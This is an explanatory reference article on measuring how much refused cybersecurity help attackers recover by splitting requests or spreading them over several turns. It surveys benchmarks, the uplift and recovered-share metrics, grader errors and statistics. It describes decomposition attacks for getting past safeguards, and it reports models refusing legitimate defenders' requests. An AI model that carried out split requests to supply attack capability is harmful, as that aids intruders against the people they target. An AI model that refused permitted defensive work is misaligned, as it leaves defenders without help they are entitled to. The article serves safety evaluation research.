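# Measuring how much refused cyber assistance can be recovered by splitting the request

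## Refusals, split requests and uplift

Large language models can find flaws in source code, explain how an intruder got into a network, and write programs that test whether a weakness is real. As agents, which run commands on a computer and act on the results, they can carry out many steps of this work with little supervision. Developers make their models decline some of it because the same help would be useful to criminals. However, a model that declines a task may still do much of the same work when a user splits it into smaller requests that each look ordinary on their own. Researchers study this under the name decomposition.

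Several research groups have tried to measure how much refused help an attacker can recover by splitting a request. A raw success rate means little by itself, because help counts as recovered only if the model first refused it, and recovered help is not a serious concern if the attacker could have got it from a free tool.

### Dual use

Security work is dual-use, meaning the same activity serves both defenders and attackers. A program's maintainer reviews its code to find weaknesses, and so does a thief with a stolen copy. A crash that a developer investigates to fix it may show an attacker a way in. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of scanning a private code base for common security flaws, which may be legitimate testing or the first step in a breach.

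Anthropic considers every security capability dual-use to some extent. For its model Claude Fable 5, it sorts these capabilities into four categories by how much they benefit attackers compared with defenders. Prohibited use includes ransomware, malware and data theft, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. High-risk dual use includes exploit development (writing a program that turns a flaw into unauthorised control) and penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with the client's permission. Low-risk dual use includes collecting public information about a system, and the benign category includes debugging, log analysis and installing patches.

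Anthropic says that legitimate work in the high-risk category differs from harmful work in who does it and under what authorisation. OpenAI makes the same distinction. Its definition of cyber abuse includes dual-use activity by anyone who acts with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. The text of a request seldom establishes who is asking or what they are authorised to do.

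Safeguards that judge a request by its surface features also fail defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) draws on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It found that models refused legitimate defensive requests that contained attack vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff wanted to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions, but the providers' safeguards blocked the material, which was full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

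Dual use also comes in degrees, which *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure. It took 430 tasks built on known software flaws and security competitions, and divided each into three phases: analysis of the flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and an exploit. Three security experts graded every proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher grades for those that leave an attacker less work. To check the grades, the team asked two open-weight models for the exploit, with and without the finished proof of concept. Having it raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks at grade 4 and from 14 to 17 of 24 at grade 3. MiMo V2.6 Pro rose from 21 to 26 of 27 at grade 4 and from 11 to 18 of 24 at grade 3.

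The intermediate pieces of an attack can differ greatly in difficulty, so counting the pieces a model supplies is a poor measure of how much it helped. The grades are also rough. Pairs of experts gave a task the same grade only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on which side of the line between grades 2 and 3 it fell.

### How a refusal arises

A model may refuse because its developer trained it to. According to Linder and colleagues, the developer typically starts from a detailed written policy, derives examples from it (some from people, some synthetic), and trains the model to decline what the policy forbids. The refusal is then the model's own answer. This training leaves inconsistencies. Linder and colleagues report that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its preamble.

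A classifier is a separate system that checks requests, answers or both, and blocks what it flags, regardless of how the main model would have replied. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that have been prompted or fine-tuned to detect specific kinds of policy violation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as credential theft, and added classifier-based monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity. Both companies also search past traffic for abuse, which is slower and doesn't block requests as they are made.

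The distinction between a model's own refusals and the provider's separate filters matters when judging claims that a model's safeguards have failed. When a researcher announced that he had coaxed Fable 5 past its refusals, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), because overcoming the model's conversational refusals leaves the separate classifiers in force. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its description of where the protection sits is consistent with an outside count. Across the seven closed-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested, 5,586 of 5,614 recorded refusals (99.5%) came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. The other 28 were explicit refusals by the model itself.

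Saebo and colleagues stopped each run as soon as a filter intervened, so the model had no chance to refuse if a filter acted early. The 99.5% figure therefore reflects which safeguard acted first and does not imply that the trained refusals were absent or weak.

Refusals also come at different points in a task. GPT-6 Astra refused immediately in 863 of 865 cases, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of 246,873 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) before a filter stopped it. In twelve of the refused phases, all with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. A study that records only whether the model refused would count those twelve as safe. Studies therefore need to measure both the refusal rate (the share of tasks that a model explicitly declines) and the attack success rate (the share of harmful tasks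 completed in full, by the study's own test).

Whether a model refuses a request also depends on the account. OpenAI offers vetted security workers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer obstacles to code review, malware analysis and patch checking, and a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised penetration testing. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests by setting its classifiers with a safety margin, so that a request must look clearly safe to pass. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some refused requests are therefore harmless, and a study that counts every recovered answer as misuse will overstate the harm.

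### Why a judge of single requests misses the purpose

Linder and colleagues propose grading each request on five properties, one of which is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying. The scale for that property runs from no contribution to near-full automation. A scan for flaws alone rates as a minimal contribution, and a request that covers everything from the scan to attacks on outside targets rates at the top. Even if each grade is right, many requests that each contribute a little can together cover the whole attack without any single grade rising.

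Linder and colleagues admit that judging individual prompts is necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to add controls that consider the whole conversation and the user's history. Their example is GTG-1002, an AI-assisted espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in 2025. They argue that requests that looked minor one by one could together have provided decisive parts of the attack. This inference is plausible but unproven, and it rests on a published account that left out many technical details.

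Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, consider it impossible to detect misuse split across requests from individual prompts. They propose a stateful defence, in which the provider keeps a buffer of each user's past requests and answers and blocks the user once the buffer contains enough evidence of misuse. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, instead change what evaluators measure, testing what an asker can answer after the exchange that they could not answer before.

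OpenAI reports that it improved the ability of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to handle context from across conversations. It also claims that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the risk emerges from the broader context rather than from any single request. These are the company's own assessments. Reviewing more context also does not remove the problem of dual use. An honest security analyst's month of work also includes scans, crash reports and questions about attack techniques, so a provider that looks at the whole month still has to decide whether the user's intent is malicious.

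### Direct, split and multi-turn requests

A direct request states the whole task plainly in one message. A split request divides the same task into several smaller requests, each harmless when read alone. In the strict form of the test, each request opens a new session, where the model has no record of the others. A multi-turn request spreads the task over successive messages in one conversation, where the model can see all the earlier messages. Split and multi-turn requests test different things, though writers sometimes treat them as variants of one trick.

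With independent sessions, neither the model nor a filter confined to one session can connect the parts. Something outside those sessions has to keep the plan and combine the answers. Brown and colleagues give that work to a weaker model that does not refuse and that the attacker runs himself. The score therefore depends on both the guarded model's ability to answer the parts and the weaker model's ability to use the answers. A low score may mean that the guarded model withheld its help or that the weaker model could not use the help it got.

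In one long conversation, the guarded model can combine the pieces itself and build on its earlier work, which should raise the chance of success. But the conversation also accumulates evidence of the user's goal, so a refusal should become more likely. Theory does not determine which effect is larger, so Brown and colleagues score an established multi-turn attack and their split requests as separate conditions, each beside the direct request.

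Saebo and colleagues ran a small comparison in which GPT-5.6 Terra attempted 50 tasks, each split into analysis, proof of concept and exploit phases. In one condition the agent started every phase with a fresh context, and in the other it carried its context from phase to phase. The number of refusals was similar, at 44 with fresh context and 41 with carried context. With carried context, explicit refusals by the model rose from 1 to 6, while stops by the provider's filter fell from 43 to 35. The agent also needed fewer turns for the exploit phase, 5.3 on average against 15.2, and its rate of verified success on risky phases was 6 percentage points higher.

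The experiment covers one model, 50 tasks and a single run, and Saebo and colleagues call for more testing. It does not test split requests in the sense above, since the last phase still asks openly for an exploit. It does suggest that the total number of refusals can hide changes in where they come from, and that memory of earlier steps saves an agent a good deal of work. Scores from long conversations and scores from independent sessions should not be treated as interchangeable.

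### Recovered, compared with what?

When a model refuses a task but then supplies its parts, measuring how much of the refused help the user recovered takes two comparisons. Comparing the result with the same model's response to the direct request shows how much splitting added. Comparing it with the score of a similarly capable model that does not refuse (papers call it helpful-only) shows how much of the available help was recovered.

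A third comparison accounts for the attacker's other tools. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as the difference between success with the guarded model's help and the success of a weak, freely available model on the same tasks. They insist on hard tasks because if the weak model can already do the work, uplift is close to zero however easily the guarded model's safeguards can be bypassed.

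In a dispute over Fable 5, someone reported a way past its safeguards that yielded, among other things, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. Anthropic, the model's developer, then ran the same exercise on at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and every one produced the same demonstration. Although the safeguard had failed, the attacker appears, from Anthropic's own test, to have gained almost nothing on that vulnerability.

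An uplift figure also applies only to the date of its baseline, because other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives the hypothetical example of a user tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects it, and the same output from the same jailbreak rates zero.

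Four kinds of evidence bear on the question:

- Experiments on text answers put security questions with known answers to a model, directly and in parts, and count the correct replies. They are cheap to repeat, but a correct reply is still some way from a break-in.
- Experiments with acting agents let the model run commands in a sealed environment and test whether the attack works. For 86 of their 430 tasks, for instance, Saebo and colleagues run the submitted exploit against a vulnerable and a patched copy of the target, and accept it only if it succeeds on the vulnerable copy alone.
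- Attackers' logs, which developers hold and publish in part, record what real groups asked for and received. They lack a control: nobody knows what the same group would have done without the model.
- Trials with people give a model to some participants and withhold it from others, then compare how far each group gets. They come closest to attacker uplift, the gain that a real person or group draws from the model over the other tools open to them, and they take the most time and money to run.

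## How recovered help is calculated

To work out how much refused help splitting recovers, a researcher needs four success rates, all measured on the same tasks:

- **Direct request:** the guarded model (the capable model with its safeguards in place) gets the task whole.
- **Split request:** the same model gets it in parts.
- **Weak baseline:** a freely available willing model attempts the task alone.
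- **Willing model:** a model as strong as the guarded one, but without refusals, attempts the task. Its score is the ceiling.

### Why each score matters

The direct score shows whether the model withheld anything. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a well-known misuse dataset without refusing. On questions from that dataset, splitting gave lower accuracy than asking outright. A study that reported only the split score would have counted help the models gave freely as help recovered by splitting.

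A high direct score can mean that the safeguards are weak or that the tasks were never forbidden. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier benchmark. Making these requests directly had succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

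Without the split score, a study only shows how the model treats people who state their purpose openly.

The weak baseline measures how much of the split score the attacker could have reached without the split requests. It also corrects for guessing. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that refuses scores 0% and a model that guesses scores about 25%. The split score could therefore be about 25 points higher than the direct score even if the split requests produced nothing useful, because the attacker still picks an answer.

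The measured gain can depend heavily on the choice of weak model. When Brown and colleagues split biology questions and sent the parts to GPT-5, the gain was 37 points with Llama-3.1-405B as the weak model and zero with Qwen3-235B. Llama scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused some questions, so some of the 37 points reflect those refusals. The baseline therefore has to be a model that does not refuse the questions.

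Without a ceiling, a low split score is hard to interpret. If split requests succeed on 30% of tasks, the safeguards may have blocked the rest, or the tasks may have been too hard for any model of that strength. The ceiling is also the hardest score to obtain. Developers and their red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) often have unreleased versions of a model that don't refuse, but outside researchers usually have to substitute an open model of different ability. They can avoid this mismatch when the model being tested is itself open-weight. In a side experiment, Brown and colleagues used a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to stop refusing, as the upper reference for the ordinary version, which gives a proper ceiling, though only for a small model.

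Another useful control tests whether splitting a question and assembling the answers helps a weak model even when the guarded model contributes nothing. Brown and colleagues had their weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, do every step, including answering the parts. It scored roughly 28% to 33%, not far above guessing, so the larger gains in their main experiment came from the guarded model's answers.

### Misuse uplift

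In symbols, the misuse uplift of Brown and colleagues is:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is the set of tasks, r_attack is the attacker's success rate with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the weak baseline.

A usable task must be too hard for the weak model. The guarded model must also refuse it, because otherwise the task doesn't test the safeguards. Finally, a strong, willing model must be able to do it, because a task that no model can do scores zero in every condition.

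To find such tasks, they generated 4,800 candidate questions. They kept a question if three strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet refused it, and their weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. The same process gave 15 cybersecurity questions.

This filtering lowers the weak baseline and the direct score by construction, so the uplift applies to an unusually hard and heavily refused set of questions. An attacker's own tasks might show less uplift. The difficulty filter also lets some easier questions through, because a weak model that gets a question right half the time will still fail at least four of five runs about 19% of the time. Agreement between three models is treated as the correct answer, so if all three make the same mistake, the answer key is wrong.

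The ceiling can be below 100% even when the models that vetted the questions agreed. Qwen3 was one of the three vetting models, yet Qwen3-235B scored only 73% when asked the biology questions directly. Researchers therefore need to measure the ceiling.

A difference in success rates also leaves out speed. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who already has a copy of the model but can only run it at one token per second, while the developer serves it at 100. Using the developer's service would still help the attacker a great deal. A study would detect this benefit only if it gave both conditions the same time limit.

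### Recovered share

Misuse uplift compares the attacker's result with his free alternative. To compare it with what the refusals withheld, the calculation needs the ceiling:

Recovered share = (split − direct) / (willing − direct)

This ratio is this reference's own calculation, not a published measure. It is the share of the ability withheld by refusals that an attacker recovers by splitting the task. At 0%, splitting recovers nothing, and at 100% it recovers everything, so refusals only add the work of splitting the task.

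Suppose a study has 100 tasks, with figures invented for illustration. Direct requests succeed on 5 tasks, split requests on 40, the weak model alone on 20 and the willing model on 80. A writer could report any of these as the headline:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of split requests | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Split compared with direct | 40 / 5 | 8 times as many |
| Gap over direct | 40 − 5 | 35 points |
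| Misuse uplift | 40 − 20 | 20 points |
| Recovered share | 35 / 75 | 47% |

This experiment could be described either as "splitting makes the model eight times as dangerous" or as "the model adds 20 points to what a free tool can do."

The figures also depend on different inputs. If a better free model raised the weak baseline from 20 to 38, misuse uplift would fall to 2 points and the rest of the table would stay the same. If the willing model could do only 45 of the tasks, the recovered share would rise to 88% and the other figures would not change. The recovered share is unstable when refusals withhold little. With a direct score of 70 and a ceiling of 80, each extra success from splitting raises it by 10 percentage points.

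The subtraction also doesn't show which tasks succeeded. In the example, the 40 tasks completed by splitting might include all 20 that the weak model can do, so an attacker with both tools would complete 40. But if the two sets don't overlap, the attacker could complete 60, and the guarded model would have added 40 tasks, twice the misuse uplift. Readers need published results for each task to know how much the two sets overlap.

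### What counts as success

A split task can fail at several points, and studies differ in how far along they measure. In order, the possible outcomes are:

1. **Parts answered:** the guarded model responds to the smaller requests instead of refusing them.
2. **Parts correct:** the responses are accurate.
3. **Parts assembled:** a person or a weaker model combines them into a complete answer to the original task.
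4. **Result works:** the finished product does what it should when someone runs it.

The rates can fall quickly from one outcome to the next. Suppose a task has six parts, the model answers each part 90% of the time, and each answer is correct 90% of the time. A study could accurately report that the model answered 90% of the requests. But if the parts succeed or fail independently, the model answers all six in 53% of tasks and gets all six right in 28%, before anyone tries to assemble the answers.

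The kind of grader largely determines which outcome a study measures. The simplest method, refusal matching, looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other response as a success. It is easy to run and repeat, but it only measures whether the model answered. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, because a response can avoid an explicit refusal and still contain nothing useful. The problem is worse for split requests, because their parts are designed to look harmless and the model will seldom refuse them, whether or not its answers are useful.

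Many studies instead use a language model to judge whether the answer fulfils the harmful request. The judge can measure correctness and completeness as far as its knowledge allows. Mu tested six widely used automatic graders, most of them built on a general language model, against human labels. The best, JADES, breaks the original question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers and wrongly marked 5.8% of the failures as successes.

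Graders that gave a single overall verdict did worse. On a harder set of 330 answers with no outright refusals, only 64.7% of the successes that JailbreakBench's judge reported were real. Mu's percentages imply that the judge marked about 85 answers as successes, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel, its overall success rate of 26% was close to the 22% that people found.

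These results are limited because older models wrote the answers, and each set came from researchers who had also built one of the competing graders. On the first set, Mu counted partly successful answers as successes, which is a looser standard than requiring a task to be completed in full.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that a measured success rate can depend more on the grader than on the attack. It proposes replacing the judge's single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks, which avoids false successes but misses some real ones. The experiments used only small models and single answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on answers assembled from many requests.

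An executable test, such as the one Saebo and colleagues used for exploits, runs the result and checks what happens, so it measures the final outcome. It is hard to fool, but it can undercount recovered help. An exploit that fails because of a small error, which a skilled person could fix in minutes, scores the same as a useless one. Intermediate checks reduce this problem. For example, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses checkpoints to record partial success.

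### How grader errors change the figures

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of grader errors on a success rate:

measured rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

If the grader in the invented example recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures, the direct score becomes 14 instead of 5, the split score becomes 42, the weak baseline 26 and the willing model 74. The split score's lead over the direct score shrinks from 35 points to 28, and misuse uplift from 20 to 16. The recovered share stays at 47% because the errors shrink the top and bottom of the fraction by the same proportion.

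That only holds if the grader is equally accurate in all four conditions, which is unlikely. A refusal is easy to recognise, while an answer assembled from pieces may read well and still be wrong. If the grader wrongly accepted 30% of the failed split answers and its other error rates stayed the same, the split score would be 54, misuse uplift would be 28 points and the recovered share would be 67%, even though the attacker would have gained nothing extra.

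Chouldechova and colleagues show the same effect between two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. Even if a judge is right 80% of the time on each system, the measured rates can be 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. A study of split requests would need to report them for each of the four conditions.

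### Small sets of tasks

Hard, realistic tasks are expensive to make, so studies often use few of them. The cybersecurity set built by Brown and colleagues has 15 questions. Suppose an attack succeeds on 8 of 15, or 53%. A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with that result. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a paper on an unrelated reasoning benchmark, sets out in full, is:

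(p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 8 successes in 15 tasks, the interval for the attack's success rate runs from about 30% to 75%. With 40 successes in 100 tasks, it narrows to between 31% and 50%.

Many studies use a simpler formula that assumes the average follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula performs badly on small test sets. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at extreme scores, which matters here because direct scores are often close to zero. If a model refuses all 15 direct requests, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval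 is 0% to about 20%. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative.

A large difference between two conditions can also rest on only a few questions. If the weak model alone answers 3 of the 15 questions and splitting requests gets 8 answered, including the same 3, the gain is 33 points but comes from five questions. Even if the guarded model's help made no real difference, all five would favour the same condition about one time in 16 (6%), which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

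Repeating the experiment on the same questions doesn't solve this. Bowyer and colleagues warn against treating related results as independent, and five runs on 15 questions don't give 75 independent results. Brown and colleagues ran their 50 biology questions up to five times and report margins of two or three points for most scores. If those questions are a sample of everything an attacker might ask, the standard error from the choice of questions alone could be as large as 7 points.

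### The best of many attempts

A model's answers to the same request vary, so an attacker can ask more than once. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring repeated attempts. One averages success over all attempts at each task. The other counts a task as a success if any attempt works, which always gives a rate at least as high and often much higher. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

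Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack took the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When they sent unmodified harmful requests to an older open model 50 times each and counted a request as successful if any try worked, the success rate was 83%.

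A fair comparison therefore gives each condition the same number of attempts. A split request already involves several calls to the guarded model. Brown and colleagues allow each attack twelve calls per task, so a direct request should also get twelve. In the invented example, the direct score was 5%. If every task had a 5% chance of success on each try, twelve tries would raise the score to 46%, above the 40% for split requests. But if five tasks always succeeded and the other 95 never did, the score would stay at 5%. The single-try average is the same in both cases, so researchers have to run the repeated attempts.

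More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly accepts 5.8% of failed answers, the rate that Mu measured for JADES on the first set, and its errors are independent, it has a 51% chance of accepting at least one of twelve failed answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that studies usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any answer. It corrects for this by multiplying each success rate by the share of flagged answers that are real successes. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many attempts fell from first place to last after the correction.

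Repeated attempts also help an attacker only if he can tell which one worked. He can run an exploit to see whether it succeeds, so for tasks with an executable test it makes sense to count a success if any attempt works. If he asks a question he can't answer himself, twelve different replies may leave him no better off, and the average over attempts better measures what he gained.

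## What models refuse when asked directly, and over several turns

The recovered share is measured against the direct score, which depends on how often a model refuses the whole task when a user asks for it openly. Published refusal rates range from near zero to near 100%. Part of that spread comes from differences between the models, and the rest comes from which prompts researchers chose and how they counted refusals.

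### Thirteen collections of malicious requests

Researchers usually measure direct refusal with a fixed collection of prompts that ask for malicious code. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) compared thirteen public collections released between July 2023 and October 2025. They searched the academic literature up to May 2026 and kept only collections that test whether a model declines to write or run malicious software, excluding tests of security knowledge and of accidental flaws in a model's ordinary code. They reran none of the tests and used the figures that each collection's makers published.

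The collections contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts. People wrote some of the prompts by hand, but language models wrote the largest sets. One team started from malicious programs that it found on GitHub and in technical forums. Most collections cover trojans, data theft, ransomware and phishing. Few cover attacks on firmware (the low-level software built into devices) or attacks through a supplier's software, and only a small share of the prompts concern methods for staying inside a system after a break-in. Their refusal rates are therefore weak evidence about the later stages of an intrusion.

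Four of the collections show how far the published rates differ:

| Collection | Prompts | Reported refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 short harmful instructions, 129 of them for code | Close to 100% for plainly worded requests |
| MalwareBench | 320 plain requests for malicious code, each also in eleven disguised versions | 61% plain, 40% disguised |
| RMCBench | 473 requests to write malicious code or work on existing code | 40% for writing from a description, 12% for working on existing code |
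| CIRCLE | 1,260 requests to run code that uses up a computer's resources | 7.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.5% for its GPT-4.1 |

Each team also tested different models, so the rows are not a fair comparison of the prompts. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by running the same nine open models on several prompt collections. All nine refused at least 94% of AdvBench's coding prompts, but they refused between 9% and 66% of RMCBench's. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 97% of the AdvBench prompts and 13% of the RMCBench ones. AdvBench has circulated since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar prompts, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that explanation.

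Refusal rates also depend on the kind of output requested. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, which refused requests for information about an attack more often than matching requests for a program that carries it out, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. Readers cannot yet check these tests. If the result holds, the refusal rate for a collection containing both kinds of request will depend on the proportion of each.

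The scoring is weak throughout. None of the thirteen teams reported how often independent people labelling the same answers agreed on which were refusals. Some teams assigned the labels themselves, some used outside tools such as lists of known scam addresses, and others used automated judges. Young and Moody conclude that no collection offers human agreement figures against which to check an automated judge. That is slightly too strong, because they also report that MalwareBench compared its judges with 300 answers labelled by three experts. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 67%. A judge with that much error could easily produce a ten-point difference between two models' refusal rates.

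Ten of the thirteen collections test only single-turn requests, in which the model gets one message and gives one answer. Two others follow an agent through a task. Only MOCHA, built by Zhou and colleagues, spreads a malicious task over several turns of a conversation. Young and Moody write that multi-turn requests can lower refusal by as much as fifty percentage points, but their source is MOCHA, so the field has only one measurement of this drop.

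### How MOCHA was built

Zhou and colleagues call their method a code decomposition attack, but in the terms used here it is a multi-turn request.

The team began with 387 short phrases describing malicious software in 13 categories, including ransomware, spyware and backdoors. DeepSeek-R1, an open model they ran themselves, turned these into 1,821 plainly worded requests. It then produced 5,430 disguised single-turn versions and 3,601 multi-turn conversations of up to five requests each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the plain requests for malicious intent and rejected only one. The team also read more than 100 of the prompts, along with every prompt in its two test sets.

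These checks covered the intent of the prompts, but did not show that a model's answers to every step of a conversation would add up to a working program.

Each of the two test sets has 200 prompts. One is a random sample across the categories. The other contains only requests for logic bombs, malicious programs that lie dormant until triggered. The team kept this category out of its training data to see how models handled an unfamiliar threat.

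It tested 20 models, seven closed and thirteen open, most of them from 2024. The average rejection rate over the two test sets ranged from 2.5% for StableCode-3B to 54.5% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 48.8%, GPT-4o 33.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 13.0%. All 20 models rejected fewer logic-bomb prompts than mixed ones. Amazon supported the work through a competition, a possible conflict of interest given that its model had the highest rate, although an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, came close at 49.0%.

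A low rejection rate matters more in a capable model. Codestral, an open coding model from Mistral, rejected 5% of the malicious prompts and solved 78% of ordinary programming tasks. StableCode-3B rejected fewer prompts but solved only 54% of the tasks, so its help would probably be less useful.

### The gap between one turn and several

Rejection rates fell most from single-turn to multi-turn prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (54.1 percentage points), GPT-4o (45.0) and Claude Haiku (37.5). Zhou and colleagues give the underlying rates only in a chart, but they can be roughly estimated from other figures in the paper. About a third of the whole collection is multi-turn. If the comparison used the mixed test set, and that set has the same proportions, Qwen, which rejected 60% of prompts overall, would have rejected about 78% of single-turn prompts and 24% of multi-turn ones. The test set would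 then contain only about 66 multi-turn conversations, so the 95% interval for the multi-turn rate would be roughly 16% to 36%, still far below 78%.

The gap is therefore probably real for these models, but it can't all be attributed to spreading the task over several turns. About half of the multi-turn conversations also contain the kinds of disguise found in MOCHA's single-turn prompts. Those single-turn prompts mix plain and disguised requests, and most models rejected the plain ones fairly often and the disguised ones much less often. An experiment that isolated the effect of turns would keep the same task in the same plain words and vary only the number of messages.

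The conversations grow more suspicious as they go, and some end in an openly malicious request, which should make refusal easier. The team also wrote every message in advance. A real attacker could react to a refusal or a poor answer, so a fixed script may understate how much help he would get.

Zhou and colleagues count any help that could serve a malicious task as a successful attack, even if it is partial or comes with a warning. They detect such help by combining searches for refusal phrases and code with a language model's judgement. They did not run the code. MOCHA therefore measures whether the model answered, which is the lowest step on the ladder of outcomes from answered parts to a working result. It also has no weak baseline and no willing model, so nobody can calculate misuse uplift or a recovered share from it.

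In the examples that Zhou and colleagues present as good behaviour, the model helps while the conversation looks harmless and refuses once the malicious aim becomes clear. By then the user may already have several useful pieces of code, and the rejection rate does not measure this help.

### Training models to refuse more

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned nine of the open models, each on 10,084 MOCHA prompts mixed with about 10,000 ordinary programming tasks included to preserve its coding skill. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

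Rejection rose by about 25 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B went from 49.0% to 79.8%, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B from 3.8% to 35.0%. Rejection also rose for logic bombs, which the models had not seen in training, with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B going from 38% to 71%. On four older collections, the average gain was about 20 points. Scores on ordinary programming tests barely changed, except for the smallest Qwen model, which lost about four points.

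These gains are large for so little training, but the team did not test the models on legitimate security work. Ordinary programming exercises don't resemble attacks, so a model could keep its score on them while refusing many more requests from defenders.

Adding a short instruction to put safety first and reject malicious requests raised Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's rejection rate from 14.3% to 28.5%, but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 22.8% to 18.3%. Products that run on the same model often add their own instructions, so a rate measured through one product may not apply to another.

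### Refusing the wrong people

*Defensive Refusal Bias* uses requests from a student competition. All of them were legitimate, so ideally a model would refuse none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models most often refused the work that defenders need most, such as strengthening a system against attack (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%). They refused no requests for log analysis.

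MOCHA also tested all three models, and its results give a rough picture of both kinds of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about one in five legitimate requests and let through about half of the malicious ones. GPT-4o refused one in ten legitimate requests and let through two-thirds of the malicious ones. Llama 3.3 70B refused the fewest legitimate requests, about one in fifteen, but let through more than three-quarters of the malicious ones.

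The two studies count refusals differently, however. *Defensive Refusal Bias* counts generic advice without usable detail as a refusal, because it doesn't help a defender. MOCHA counts partial help as compliance, because it might help an attacker. The same vague answer could therefore count as a refusal in one study and a successful attack in the other. A study of split requests has to score direct and split requests by the same rule, since otherwise a difference in scoring could be mistaken for recovered help.

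The competition data also suggest what the models were reacting to. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. These were different requests, so the words may not have caused the whole difference. The study has better evidence that the models refused defenders more often when they said they were authorised. The models refused 21.8% of requests that made this claim, and 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers reworded them to remove it.

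### When the target decides

A fixed list of forbidden topics leads to both refusing legitimate requests and answering dangerous ones. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests about keeping software running on a system, one for Windows computers and one for a brand of network equipment. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, puts both under the same heading. Expert graders rated the Windows request as low risk and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the network-equipment request as higher risk, much more difficult and uncommon. Refusing everything under the heading would block ordinary administrators, while allowing everything would help with the more dangerous request.

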